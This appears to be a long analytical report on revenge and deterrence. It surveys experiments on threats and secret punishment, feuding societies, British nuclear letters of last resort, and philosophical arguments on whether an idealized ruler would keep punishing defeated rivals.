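The experiment had 294 participants, who each played 20 rounds with changing partners. In half the sessions, the second player could first send a short written message. The researchers varied how much money punishing cost the second player, and in some rounds the second player could respond only after the first player had grabbed twice. Across all the games, messages raised the rate of sharing from 41 to 58 per cent.

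| Second player's loss from punishing | Sharing, no messages | Sharing, messages | Grabs punished, no messages | Grabs punished, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

Just over half of the messages were threats. In the simpler version, first players shared after 66 per cent of threats and 46 per cent of other messages. When they grabbed instead, second players who had threatened punished them 43 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had sent another message.

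Over all the games, second players punished about 30 per cent of grabs whether or not they could send messages. These equal rates could hide an effect of messages on readiness to punish, because first players grabbed more often from people who hadn't threatened them, and those people were the least likely to punish. The second players' stated plans avoid this distortion, since the researchers recorded them before the first player moved. In the simpler game, second players put their own chance of punishing at 45 per cent on average when they could send messages and 38 per cent when they couldn't.

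The comparison between threats and other messages is weaker evidence, because people chose what to send. Those who sent more threats also said they were more willing to punish unfair offers. Dufwenberg and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between people and still found more punishment after threats. But a player may have threatened mainly in rounds when she already meant to punish.

Threats helped the people who could make them. Going by the rates in the table, second players in the $3 game earned about $9.00 on average with messages and $5.80 without. Across all the games, messages raised the two players' combined earnings by $1.05, because fewer rounds ended in punishment.

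But part of this protection came from bluffing. A first player who cares only about money should grab in the $3 game unless he thinks the chance of punishment is above 10/17, or 59 per cent. This threshold ranges from 53 to 67 per cent across the five payoff schemes. Since threateners punished only 43 per cent of grabs, many first players who gave in would have earned more by grabbing. Some may have shared out of fairness, but others overestimated the danger. In the simpler game with messages, first players put the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average, above the 45 per cent that second players planned. Such overestimates benefit mimics, who never carry out their threats.

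The table also shows that second players punished much less often when punishment cost them more. Without messages, they punished 65 per cent of grabs when it cost them $1 but only 8 per cent when it cost them $5. First players were much less willing to share in the $5 game, partly because sharing left them with less. People who take revenge mainly when they lose little by it are poorly protected against an enemy they could punish only at a great loss to themselves.

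Other experiments have had mixed results. *Threats* (2019), an earlier draft by Dufwenberg and his co-authors, describes one by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which only one of five threats that could have led to punishment did so. In another, by Masclet and colleagues, threats made people contribute more to a common fund, but the effect weakened with repetition.

### When the other side can hit back

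Punishment ended the game in *Credible Threats*, so nobody could retaliate for it, but real enemies usually can. In 2008 Anna Dreber and her colleagues published *Winners don't punish*, an experiment in which pairs of people met repeatedly and could cooperate, defect or pay to make the other lose more. The option of punishing increased cooperation but not average earnings, because the losses from punishment cancelled out the gains from cooperation. The people who earned most tended not to punish. They usually answered a defection by defecting themselves, which is also retaliation but costs much less.

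In the same year, Nikos Nikiforakis tested what happens when people can punish those who have punished them. His participants could contribute to a common fund, or keep their money and still benefit from what others put in. About a quarter of punishments provoked a counter-punishment. Cooperative players became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. These groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish.

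The game of attack and retaliation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each act of retaliation provokes a new attack with probability *r*, and the victim retaliates every time. Her expected further loss, *c*, is then the original 2 plus a chance *r* of losing another 6 and starting the process again:

*c* = 2 + *r*(6 + *c*), so *c* = (2 + 6*r*)/(1 − *r*).

We again assume that a fifth of attackers ignore every threat. The table shows how likely the other attackers must be to recognise an avenger for her to do better than a harmless person.

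| Chance that retaliation provokes a new attack | Expected further loss | Recognition probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 26 | Impossible |

If half of attackers recognise an avenger, she therefore loses her advantage once one in five of her acts of retaliation provokes another attack. The calculation understates the benefit of revenge in one respect, because it assumes that a victim who gives way has no further trouble, but the Yanomamö villagers who failed to avenge their headman had a great deal of it.

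The length of the relationship also matters. Later in 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared common-fund games of 10 and 50 rounds. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't. Once people had learned to contribute, the possibility of punishment kept them contributing, and they rarely had to pay to punish anyone. This weakens the claim that punishment is wasteful, although participants had no separate opportunity to take revenge for being punished.

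*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) reports a similar result in an evolutionary model. Its reciprocators help anyone after receiving help, and otherwise help people of good reputation and punish people of bad reputation. They can coexist with people who never help. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, reciprocators make up three quarters of the population even without punishment. Punishment increases their share, and it raises everyone's average payoff if help is valuable enough and punishers can inflict large losses while losing little themselves.

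In the model, everyone sees the same reputations and nobody makes mistakes about them, which is not true of many feuds. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that in many societies with blood revenge, a dead man's family may avenge him even if the killer acted by accident or in self-defence. Whole families can become involved, including people who had never heard of the original offence.

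Yanomamö revenge was just as indiscriminate. Raiders made an effigy of the man they most wanted to kill, but they usually shot the first man they met. People also blamed the deaths of infants on enemy shamans, and a bereaved family might kill a visitor from the suspected village, which could start a long war. The raiders who killed the headman in 1965 were avenging an earlier death. Ten years later his village was still raiding theirs, though by then the two were nearly four days' walk apart.

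A village in this position can't make itself safe by behaving well, because its neighbours may attack it over a fever or a snakebite. The fear of revenge therefore gives it less reason to keep the peace.

### Resolve and restraint

Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that the deterrent value of a threat depends on the chance that the threatener will punish people if they provoke him minus the chance that he will punish them if they don't.

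In the game, let *q*₁ be the chance that the attacker is harmed if he attacks, and *q*₀ the chance that he is harmed if he doesn't. He expects 4 − 10*q*₁ from attacking and −10*q*₀ from not attacking, so he stays away only if *q*₁ − *q*₀ is above 0.4. Someone who punishes half of all attacks and never harms anyone else deters the attacker. Someone who punishes 90 per cent of attacks but also has a 60 per cent chance of lashing out at people who left him alone is far more frightening, but doesn't deter the attacker.

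McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, mainly discuss the first of the two chances. In their view, the threat of a nuclear second strike is credible, even though striking back can't undo the damage, because everyone understands the desire for revenge. Like Frank, they think revenge deters best when people want it for its own sake.

They explain tripwire forces the same way. A few soldiers stationed in an allied country may be unable to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make people at home angry enough to fight. Putting those soldiers in danger makes a government more likely to respond to an attack that would otherwise cause little anger at home.

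Their argument is plausible, but it rests on general psychology and historical examples, and they don't compare how often enemies attack vengeful and less vengeful leaders. In one of their examples, Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was too angry and too obsessed with communism for anyone to restrain him. This doesn't seem to have worked, which counts against a simple version of the theory. They also accept that revenge can't deter a terrorist group with no known location, or a leader who is willing to see his own country destroyed.

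McDermott and her co-authors use "revenge" more narrowly than this report usually does. They contrast it with negative reciprocity, a measured punishment that leaves room for cooperation once the offender behaves better. Revenge, in their sense, comes from hatred, is usually out of proportion to the offence and often aims to destroy the enemy. But the more a hater wants to destroy his enemy regardless of what the enemy does next, the less the enemy can gain by backing down. Hatred can therefore deter a first attack but also make a war harder to end.

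Myerson thinks weak countries have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, and strong countries of their restraint. The same should apply to a powerful ruler. His subjects don't doubt that he would punish a plot, but if he also imprisons people on suspicion, they may decide that loyalty doesn't make them safer. Myerson adds that voters tend to value resolve more than restraint, perhaps because they trust their own leaders and overlook how little their adversaries trust those leaders.

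### Where revenge is worth its price

Each side has to be able to tell what will provoke the other. When both believe that the other struck first, each sees its own attack as a punishment and the reply as a new offence, and *r* rises. Myerson suggests relying on neutral observers to judge whether a response was justified, provided the adversary sees the facts in much the same way. If an enemy attacks only because he thinks he has to punish an earlier wrong, a believable promise of restraint may stop him without any threat.

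Attackers also have to know that their victim will retaliate. If half of an avenger's acts of retaliation provoke new attacks, she can still do better than a harmless person when every attacker recognises her as an avenger, but not when only half of them do. In a city, a robber may learn about his victim's temper only after he has robbed her, which can protect her only if they meet again.

Repeated contact makes both deterrence and feuding more likely, because an attacker has time to learn from retaliation and also to strike back. Neighbours who can stop fighting once they are even, as the Yanomamö sometimes did, have much more to gain from revenge than people like the Waorani, who kept fighting until one side was gone.

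A readiness for revenge is worth most where nobody else will punish an attacker. Courts and police deter some attackers on the victim's behalf, and they may punish her if she retaliates. Setting aside the deterrence, suppose the risk of punishment adds 6 to her loss from retaliating, raising it from 2 to 8. Even if nobody ever strikes back at her for retaliating, her readiness for revenge must now prevent four in seven of the attacks she would otherwise face, instead of one in four, before it is worth having.

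In 1987, Chagnon met a young Yanomamö man who had many close relatives who had killed others in revenge and had died violently, and he was afraid that he would be next. Missionaries had sent him to the territorial capital to train as a nurse, where he discovered that laws and police existed. He went to the governor and asked him to provide them for the Yanomamö, so that they could stop fighting wars of revenge.

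## Whether people want revenge when it can no longer deter

The young Yanomamö man who asked the governor for police wanted a safer form of protection than revenge. An idealized ruler who had locked up his last rival might give up revenge as readily if he had wanted it only for protection, but perhaps not if he had also wanted it for its own sake. These motives are usually hard to tell apart, because a punishment the offender knows about both harms him and warns him. Several psychologists have tried to separate the two motives.

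### Punishing in secret

If the ruler films his rivals in cells but houses them in comfort, he can issue the warning without doing the harm. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, tested the reverse case, in which the offender is harmed but never finds out. In their game, a punisher and a bystander each have 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply whatever the trustee receives. He then returns nothing, a quarter or half of one player's share, while a computer decides what the other player gets. The punisher then receives another 5 francs, and every 10 centimes he spends takes 20 centimes from the trustee.

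In the open games, the trustee learned afterwards whether the punisher had taken money from him. In the hidden games he didn't, and he couldn't work it out from his payment, because he knew neither how much he had received nor how much the computer had sent back. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

The punishers were 111 men who each played 54 games, always against a different stranger, so even an open punishment could protect only other people.

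In the hidden games, the men spent more on punishing trustees who had sent back nothing, although a punisher who cared only about deterrence would have had no reason to treat fair and unfair trustees differently there. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) of the trustee's behaviour on spending was 0.99 in the open games and 0.74 in the hidden ones, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. Envy of the trustee's larger payoff can't explain all of this, because the men spent less on secret punishment when the computer had made the same unfair decision. They also punished in secret when the trustee had cheated the bystander, but less than when he had cheated them.

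These men would pay to make a cheat poorer even though he would never know. A man who doesn't know he has lost a few francs isn't upset about it, so this isn't quite a wish to see him suffer. The men spent more when he would find out, and Crockett and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a wish to tell him that he had broken a norm. The researchers allow that some of the men may also have wanted to hurt his feelings, in which case the experiment underestimates the desire for retribution.

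The men's own explanations were a poor guide to what they did. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 as a motive and retribution at 1.75. Men who claimed to care about deterrence did spend more in the open games than in the hidden ones (correlation 0.42). But their ratings of retribution had almost no relation to how much they punished in secret (correlation 0.02). Perhaps they were embarrassed to admit that they wanted retribution, or perhaps they didn't know they wanted it. A ruler who sincerely says he punishes only to protect the state could be mistaken in the same way, and if he were fully informed, he would know his true motives.

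### Whether secret punishment is a misfire

In *What Does Revenge Want?*, McCullough (2015) says that revenge "wants deterrence", and he hopes that once people understand this, they can design institutions that satisfy the desire in some other way. If he means that the desire evolved because it deterred attackers, secret punishment doesn't count against his view. An evolved mechanism can look irrational in conditions that Krasnow (2016) calls "evolutionarily atypical", as when marmots still hide from pictures of wolves. A laboratory where nobody can find out about a punishment is certainly atypical in this sense.

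Some evidence suggests that people punish more when it might deter. *Punishment*, a review of the subject, describes an experiment by Krasnow and his colleagues in which people spent more on punishing someone who had cheated a stranger if they expected him to cheat them too. The impulse to punish can grow with danger in this way and still persist when the danger is gone.

For an idealized person, why the desire for revenge evolved matters less than whether it would persist once they had fully taken in that punishing would deter nobody. The punishers in Crockett's study understood this well enough to pass a quiz, and they still paid to punish. But people can pass a quiz on a fact and not have it in mind while angry, so some of them might have stopped if they had thought about it for longer.

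They also had only two options, to punish or to do nothing. *Why we don't always punish* points to more recent research in which people given other options did not always prefer to punish. Some of Crockett's men might have taken compensation instead if the game had offered it. The ruler has more options, since he could send his rivals abroad or make them return what they stole.

### Whether the offender has to understand

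Odysseus tells his wife's suitors who he is before he kills them. It evidently matters to him that they know why they are about to die, even though he can't be trying to improve their future behaviour.

In *What makes revenge sweet*, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) compared two explanations of what avengers want. The "comparative suffering" hypothesis is that victims are satisfied when the offender suffers, even if only by bad luck. The "understanding" hypothesis is that victims are satisfied when the offender shows that he knows why they took revenge.

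The experiment varied whether the offender suffered through revenge or through fate, and whether he understood the reason. Gollwitzer and Denzler used a word-recognition task rather than asking victims how they felt. People tend to recognise words related to an unfulfilled goal quickly, and this advantage fades once they achieve the goal, so a satisfied avenger should be slower to recognise aggressive words. The results supported the understanding hypothesis, as victims showed more sign of having reached their goal if they had chosen revenge and the offender indicated that he understood it.

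Gollwitzer continued this work in other experiments, some of them published in *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011). Jarrett (2011) explains in *What makes revenge sweet?* that the researchers tricked students into thinking a fellow student had treated them unfairly. He also quotes Adam Smith's view that revenge often aims to give the offender "a more just sense of what he owes us". Gollwitzer's group concludes on the website of LMU Munich's *Chair of Social Psychology* that revenge can be satisfying only if the offender understands the reason for it, and describes the message as "You can't treat me that way."

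This message could be a form of deterrence, since an offender who understands it may behave better. Victims could also want it understood for its own sake, as Odysseus seems to. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, because a living offender who understands the message might also change.

These results also don't show that an offender's understanding would be enough without any punishment. In the 2009 experiment, understanding mattered when it followed revenge. The men in Crockett's study punished trustees who had no way of understanding the punishment. The two sets of results are compatible if people have some desire to make an offender worse off and find it much more satisfying when he knows why. People may also seek revenge that turns out not to satisfy them. Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that he thinks revenge is generally unlikely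 to satisfy the avenger.

### Whether revenge feels as good as people expect

A person might also want revenge because they expect to feel better afterwards. They would then want it as a means to a better mood rather than to safety. The psychologists Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) tested whether this expectation is correct in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*.

In the first experiment, 48 students played an investment game with three other players, who were really a computer program. One of these players urged everyone to invest and then stopped investing herself. She finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. Some students could then pay to fine her, losing 5 cents for every 15 cents they took from her. Others rated their mood without being told about fines, and a third group predicted how they would feel if they could fine her. After the researchers excluded three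 students who had played selfishly, each group had 15 members. Of the 15 who could fine her, 14 did, spending 51 cents on average.

A third experiment, with 75 students, repeated the first and added people who saw another player impose the fine. The results below show mood on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| | Felt, first experiment | Predicted, first experiment | Felt, third experiment | Predicted, third experiment |
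|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could fine her themselves | 3.52 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 4.43 |
| Saw another player fine her | – | – | 4.33 | 4.39 |
| No mention of a fine | 4.79 | – | 4.58 | – |

In both experiments, students who could punish felt worse than those who couldn't, and worse than others had predicted. In the first, students expected to feel better the more harshly they punished, but those who punished more harshly felt worse.

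Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that punishing kept the free rider on people's minds. At the end of the first game, everyone was thinking about her a great deal. Ten minutes later, the punishers rated how much they were still thinking about her at 4.33 out of 7, while the rating among those who had not been able to punish had fallen to 2.67. This difference in how much they thought about her statistically accounted for part of the difference in mood, though the evidence for that was weak. Being in a bad mood also seemed to make people think about her more.

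The second experiment suggests that people predict fairly accurately how they would feel after revenge, but greatly underestimate how good they would feel without it. Ninety-eight students read a description of the game and imagined playing it. They expected a mood of only 2.36 before hearing about any punishment, and 4.33 if they could punish. The students who actually played and couldn't punish had a mood of about 4.7. This comparison is only rough, because reading about a game isn't the same as playing it.

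These are small experiments, with groups of about 15, very low stakes and a wait of only ten minutes. The students in the comparison groups had never heard of the fine, so the punishers may have felt worse just because the offer reminded them of the free rider or gave them an awkward decision. People who watched somebody else fine the free rider had also heard about the fine, but they were in a better mood than the punishers, so the reminder can't be the whole explanation, though the awkward decision could be. The free rider also never gave any sign of understanding, which Gollwitzer's results suggest is what makes revenge satisfying.

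Later findings were more mixed. Research Features describes experiments by Andreas Eder and Vanessa Mitschke, who concluded that revenge is "neither wholly sweet nor wholly bitter". People who wanted revenge felt more positive after taking it, but in a follow-up study they responded even more positively when nobody was punished.

Researchers also disagree about how many people take revenge to feel better. Carlsmith and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brad Bushman and others made people angry and let them retaliate. Those who believed that letting out anger improves one's mood retaliated more harshly, unless they thought they had taken a pill that would keep their mood from changing, which suggests they were retaliating to feel better. But In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* reports later studies by Gollwitzer and Bushman in which people punished a wrongdoer whether or not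 they expected it to improve their mood. People probably take revenge both to feel better and for other reasons, and the same person may have both motives.

### What British leaders said about retaliating

Rulers may face decisions with far higher stakes than a few dollars. Britain, for example, has an unusual procedure for when nuclear deterrence fails. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, with orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British state. According to the New Statesman, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to serve an allied government or to use his own judgment. Before opening the letter, the commander checks several things, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

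By the time anyone reads a British prime minister's letter of last resort, deterrence has failed and the prime minister is probably dead, with no satisfaction to gain from revenge and no reputation to protect. Because the letter is secret, an order not to retaliate doesn't weaken the threat unless an enemy can guess what this prime minister would write. The letters would therefore be good evidence about what leaders want when retaliation can no longer protect them, but officials destroy each letter unread when its author leaves office.

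A few leaders have spoken about the decision. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said that the value of nuclear weapons lay only in deterrence, but that he would have used them if he had felt it was necessary. He had terrible doubts about this, and said that if he had survived he could "never, ever have forgiven" himself. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary and one of the people who would have decided if the prime minister Harold Wilson could not, said that the enemy had to be made to think the weapons would be used, but "In practice I would have not." Acton (2008), in *Trident on the Radio*, also reports that Healey said he would have decided against retaliating.

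Healey's answer is close to Kavka's, except that Healey relied on a bluff, which Kavka's defender can't do. Callaghan's answer is harder to classify. He didn't say he wanted the enemy to suffer, and he expected to feel guilty rather than satisfied, so he sounds like someone who would retaliate without being vindictive.

Callaghan may not have reached this view by long reflection. *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie* (Bevins, 1996) quotes him telling the historian Peter Hennessy that he didn't think he had ever "sat down and contemplated" the decision. He had taken part in exercises that led up to the point of firing or surrendering, and found them unpleasant. When he spoke to Hennessy, he said only that he would have made whatever decision was appropriate.

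The *New Statesman* could not establish the source of online claims that John Major, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown all thought retaliation would be pointless. The reliable record therefore consists of statements by two other men about a decision they never had to make.

### Brandt's test

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of whether a desire is rational. A person repeatedly calls to mind the available facts that bear on the desire, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, without anyone praising him, shaming him or preaching to him. The desire is rational if it would survive this process, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would fade. For example, a man who avoids all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his aversion if he kept picturing the many dogs that have never hurt anyone.

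Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. If people learn desires by association, they can also unlearn them, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that is no longer followed by food.

This requires more of the ruler than listening to an adviser, because he has to absorb the facts. It also gives him less freedom than CEV, because he can't skip the facts that might weaken his hatred, as a ruler in charge of his own reflection could.

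Brandt's test works best on a desire that depends on a mistaken forecast. Suppose the ruler punishes his rivals because he thinks he would be miserable if he didn't. He may still be wrong after years of punishing them, because he knows how he feels after punishing but not how he would have felt otherwise. In Carlsmith's first experiment, every punisher thought they would have felt worse if they had not been able to punish, but the people who could not punish were in a better mood. In Brandt's test, the ruler would learn how the two outcomes compare and go over the comparison again and again. If he would be happier without the prison, his wish to keep it for the sake of his mood should fade.

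The test depends on how this particular ruler would feel, not on how the average student felt ten minutes after losing a few dollars. If Eder and Mitschke are right that revenge can bring some pleasure, he might be someone who enjoys it, and his desire would then survive the test. So would the desire of a parent who wants her child's murderer punished but never expected to enjoy it.

A wish to be understood is more complicated. Suppose the ruler wants his rivals to grasp that they betrayed him. One rival may have grasped it in his first week in prison, and if the ruler realizes this, the wish gives him no further reason to hold that rival. Another may always believe he was right to rebel. Punishing him longer can't satisfy the wish, which might weaken if the ruler repeatedly pictures this failure. A third might come to understand through a trial or a long conversation, without having to suffer.

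In all three cases, the facts count against continued imprisonment, though the wish to be understood may survive. A ruler who found out that he had been a tyrant would have a worse problem, because his rivals may fully understand why he punished them and still think he deserved to be overthrown.

That leaves the wish to see an enemy worse off whether or not he understands, which secret punishment suggests some people have. If the ruler learned as a boy to associate beaten enemies with safety, the association might break once he repeatedly pictured prisoners whose suffering makes nobody safer. If the wish is closer to an instinct, as Wiegman believes, it may not fade. Wiegman suggests that an avenger may seek revenge regardless of whether it is satisfying or otherwise desirable, as long as it seems a fitting response to the provocation. If so, information about the benefits of revenge would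 not affect his desire for it.

The ruler would also have to picture his prisoners' suffering, and he might pity them or enjoy it. Brandt's test is neutral between these reactions, and if the ruler still wanted them to suffer, his desire would count as rational. Brandt accepted this even for a desire that is too deeply rooted to fade.

Some philosophers take this as a reason to doubt the test, because vividness can also destroy sensible desires. Someone who kept picturing digestion in detail might lose the wish to dine with friends, but it would be odd to conclude that the wish had been irrational. Similarly, if the ruler lost his hatred only because watching so much suffering had made him feel sick, he could say that losing it did not show it had been irrational.

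Nobody has put a person who wants revenge through anything like the full process of reflection. The men in Crockett's study had to face, in game after game, the fact that their punishments were secret, but their losses were small and the offenders were strangers. Callaghan's exercises were more serious, and he still thought he might have fired. But in them he rehearsed the decision, and presumably didn't have to picture the burned cities repeatedly.

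### What the origin of the desire shows

The ruler would learn where his desire for revenge came from. In *Moral tribes*, the psychologist Joshua Greene thinks this should undermine the belief that making wrongdoers suffer is worthwhile for its own sake. Natural selection gave people a taste for punishment because punishment stabilised cooperation and so helped them pass on their genes. Greene writes that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if this taste also matched the true principles of justice. He finds it more reasonable to regard the taste as a "useful illusion".

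His argument has the following steps:

1. People believe that wrongdoers ought to suffer largely because of how they feel about wrongdoing.
2. They have these feelings because the feelings had useful effects in the past.
3. The feelings would have had the same effects whether or not suffering is ever good in itself.
4. So having the feelings is no evidence that it is.

Elsewhere Greene compares the desire to punish to the taste for sweet things. John Howard Society's *the desire to punish* quotes him as saying it works automatically and inflexibly, so circumstances can fool it, as artificial sweeteners fool the tongue. On this view, punishing feels right to Crockett's secret punishers even though the benefit that explains the feeling is absent.

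In *The Evolution of Retribution*, Wiegman (2017) suggests that anger makes people value revenge independently of its consequences, and that this helps produce the intuition that wrongdoers should suffer even when no good will come of it. Retributivists treat that intuition as evidence for their theory. Wiegman argues that if anger evolved to produce the intuition because of its biological consequences, the intuition no longer supports a theory on which consequences are irrelevant. In *Doubts about Retribution*, Wiegman (2022) extends the argument from the claim that punishment is good in itself to the claim that it is right in itself.

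Retributivists can answer that anger is not their only reason. Someone might think calmly that a thief has taken an unfair advantage and ought to lose it, and the evolution of anger would not undermine that thought. Wiegman says only that anger contributes to retributive intuitions, so his argument removes only the support that comes from anger, and it is unclear how much would be left. *Hitting Retributivism Where It Hurts* (Hanna, 2019) presents evidence that many people's intuitions conflict with the view that it is good in itself for people to get what they deserve. If so, retributivists can't simply appeal to what everyone feels.

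Evolution shaped sympathy too, which is awkward for Greene because he wants to discredit some moral judgments and keep others. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he argues that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, comes from psychological processes that are "more cognitive" and more likely to involve real moral reasoning. He admits his argument is speculative. But reasoning about results still has to start from the idea that some results are better than others, and the belief that suffering is bad probably has an evolutionary history too.

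Parents' love for their children also has an evolutionary explanation. People are here because their ancestors cared for their young, but a mother who learns this doesn't conclude that her love is an illusion. Even when love brings no evolutionary benefit, as when adoptive parents love a child who isn't related to them, nobody thinks the parents would stop if they understood biology. The ruler can likewise say that his hatred of rivals who can no longer hurt him is his own, whatever purpose it once served.

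Greene's argument is about evidence, which love doesn't need in the way a belief does. A mother can love her son without thinking that he has special importance in the universe. Likewise, a ruler who just wants his rivals to suffer isn't claiming that their suffering is good in itself, so Greene's argument doesn't apply to him. Learning where the desire came from probably wouldn't weaken it under Brandt's test either, just as people don't stop liking sugar when they learn why their ancestors needed it.

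Love and revenge do differ in one important way, which is that the child benefits from being loved while the prisoner is worse off for being hated. This may be an excellent reason to keep the love and give up the hatred, but it has nothing to do with evolution, and would be just as good if the ruler had learned to hate from his father. It will move him only if he cares at least a little about what happens to his prisoners.

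Greene's argument is more likely to affect a ruler who thinks he is doing justice. Suppose he has never admitted to hating anyone and says he keeps his rivals in prison because traitors deserve it. His only reason for believing this is a moral truth is that it seems obvious to him. Once he learns that it would seem just as obvious if it were false, he needs another reason to believe it. If he can't find one, and he cares about being just, he has a reason to release his rivals.

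## Whether deterrence justifies punishing enemies who are already beaten, and how severely

A ruler who no longer believes that traitors deserve to suffer could still say that punishing them keeps him safe. But in the opening case nobody is left who could threaten him, so he has to show either that somebody is still watching or that he has reason to keep a policy adopted when he had rivals.

### Who might still be watching

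If the ruler judges each act by what it will achieve, he should punish his prisoners only to prevent a future attack. In the game of attack and retaliation, the victim loses 6 from an attack and another 2 by retaliating. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new rival will appear. Even if punishing the old rivals were certain to deter the new one, the ruler would lose 2 to save an average of 0.6. Punishment would be worthwhile only if the chance of a new rival were above one in three, or higher still if the punishment might not deter him.

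A new rival would also know what the ruler had already done, so after ten years of punishment he would learn almost nothing from an eleventh. A sudden release might look like weakness, but the ruler could avoid this by announcing a fixed sentence and keeping to it. Myerson observes that leaders may use force even against a minor provocation, because accepting the losses shows that they are willing to fight. Tormenting prisoners doesn't show this, since they can't hit back.

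The ruler might instead want plotters to fear his daughter after she inherits the throne. His use of prison is weak evidence of what she would do, so she would have to build most of her reputation herself. Myerson thinks a country's commitments can outlast its leaders if voters understand the value of keeping them, but that long-term commitments are less credible when a regime rests on a small elite.

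Distant civilizations are a more unusual audience for deterrence. In the comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, one reader suggested that advanced civilizations may simulate one another to establish contact. The reader thought Putin would be ambitious enough to try this even when it was unwise, and would be more belligerent than most people towards whatever he found. Habryka replied that a smarter ruler wouldn't make the mistake of threatening distant civilizations, and that his AI would warn him against it. The reader answered that the risk could be rational for a ruler who worried less than most people about very bad outcomes.

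Neither of them suggested that Putin should punish his old enemies to impress other civilizations, and it would be a poor way to do so. *What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that the preferences of very powerful civilizations might set norms for everyone else. Messages between such civilizations could take so long that each encounter would effectively be the only one. Outsiders might be able to check what a civilization did at its borders, but not deep inside them, where the ruler would keep his prison. If so, faked footage of the prisoners suffering would impress outsiders as much as real suffering.

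They might instead predict his actions by working out how he reasons. The post calls this the most speculative way for norms to form, because very different civilizations may not be able to model each other reliably.

If the strangers do find out about the prison, they learn how the ruler treats people at his mercy, not how he would respond to an attack by an equal. They may conclude that he would treat them the same way if they ever gave in to him. Myerson warns that an adversary who expects no restraint in return for backing down may decide it is better to fight now. The post also suggests that shared norms might forbid making artificial minds suffer, in which case a ruler who tormented digital copies of his enemies would be advertising that he had broken those norms.

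### Keeping to a policy after victory

Under updateless choice, the ruler follows the policy that looked best before anyone attacked him, so his reason to punish doesn't depend on anyone else seeing it. That policy can call for punishing enemies he has already beaten. He can't punish plotters who succeed, so he can only threaten plotters with what will happen if they fail. If he were known to forgive everyone he defeated, plotters would have nothing to fear except the fighting itself.

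But the policy is worth following only if the plotters' choices depended on what he would do after learning all the facts and thinking everything through. They knew him before he had done either, and judged him by his temper and record.

Suppose a hundred people thought about joining the plot. Sixty gave up because they knew he was vengeful, and forty went ahead. This doesn't show that the recognition probability, *p*, was 0.6, because nobody knew what he would conclude after centuries of reflection. The sixty would have given up even if he was going to end up merciful. In deciding what to do now, he should count only people who would have acted differently if his reflection was going to lead him to a different conclusion, and there may have been none.

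The recognition condition is *p*(1 − *u*) > *c*/(*h* + *c*), and the right side was 0.25 in the original game. If *p* is zero, the ruler's policy fails this condition, even if his temper frightened many people.

He might reply that his temper was a clue to what he would eventually conclude, since people who hate intensely may be more likely to go on hating. This could be true, but the plotters would have seen the same temper even if he were going to open the prison tomorrow. His temper frightened them, and his decision now has no effect on what they saw then.

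Jeremy Bentham made a similar point about law in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he argued that distinctions too complex for the people whose conduct they should influence are worse than useless. A penalty that depends on the outcome of perfect reflection is too complex for almost anyone to follow.

There could be exceptions. A rival might have used a very capable AI to predict quite well what the ruler would decide on reflection. Or the ruler may have had a simple rule, such as life imprisonment for plotters, and some plotters may have correctly guessed that he would never abandon it. But even these rivals could have taken into account only the punishment they foresaw. If they expected to spend the rest of their natural lives in prison, the policy gives him no reason to use later technology to keep them alive and in pain for a million years.

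### When punishment costs almost nothing

The ruler has a better argument if he is so rich, with the resources of a whole planet or galaxy, that he would hardly notice the expense of a prison. Suppose *c* is 0.001 instead of 2, while *h* is still 6. The threshold falls to 0.001/6.001, or about 1 in 6,000. If a fifth of attackers ignore every threat, *p* only has to be above about 1 in 4,800. He can't easily rule out that one plotter in 4,800 would have correctly foreseen his decision.

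This calculation leaves out the prisoners' suffering. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1968), an economic analysis of law enforcement, includes it. Becker calculates a punishment's social cost by adding the offender's loss to everyone else's losses and subtracting anyone else's gains. A fine has a social cost of about zero, because someone else receives the money. Torture gives no one else a gain that offsets the offender's loss, so its social cost is at least as large as that loss.

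We can include the enemy's welfare by giving it a weight *w* relative to the ruler's own. If the punishment makes an enemy lose *S*, then *c* is 0.001 + *wS*. The attack also gave the enemy 4, so *h* becomes 6 − 4*w*. The table shows the share of attacks the policy has to prevent, first for the original penalty of 10 and then for one a thousand times worse.

| Weight on the enemy's welfare (*w*) | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 10,000 |
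|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 94% |
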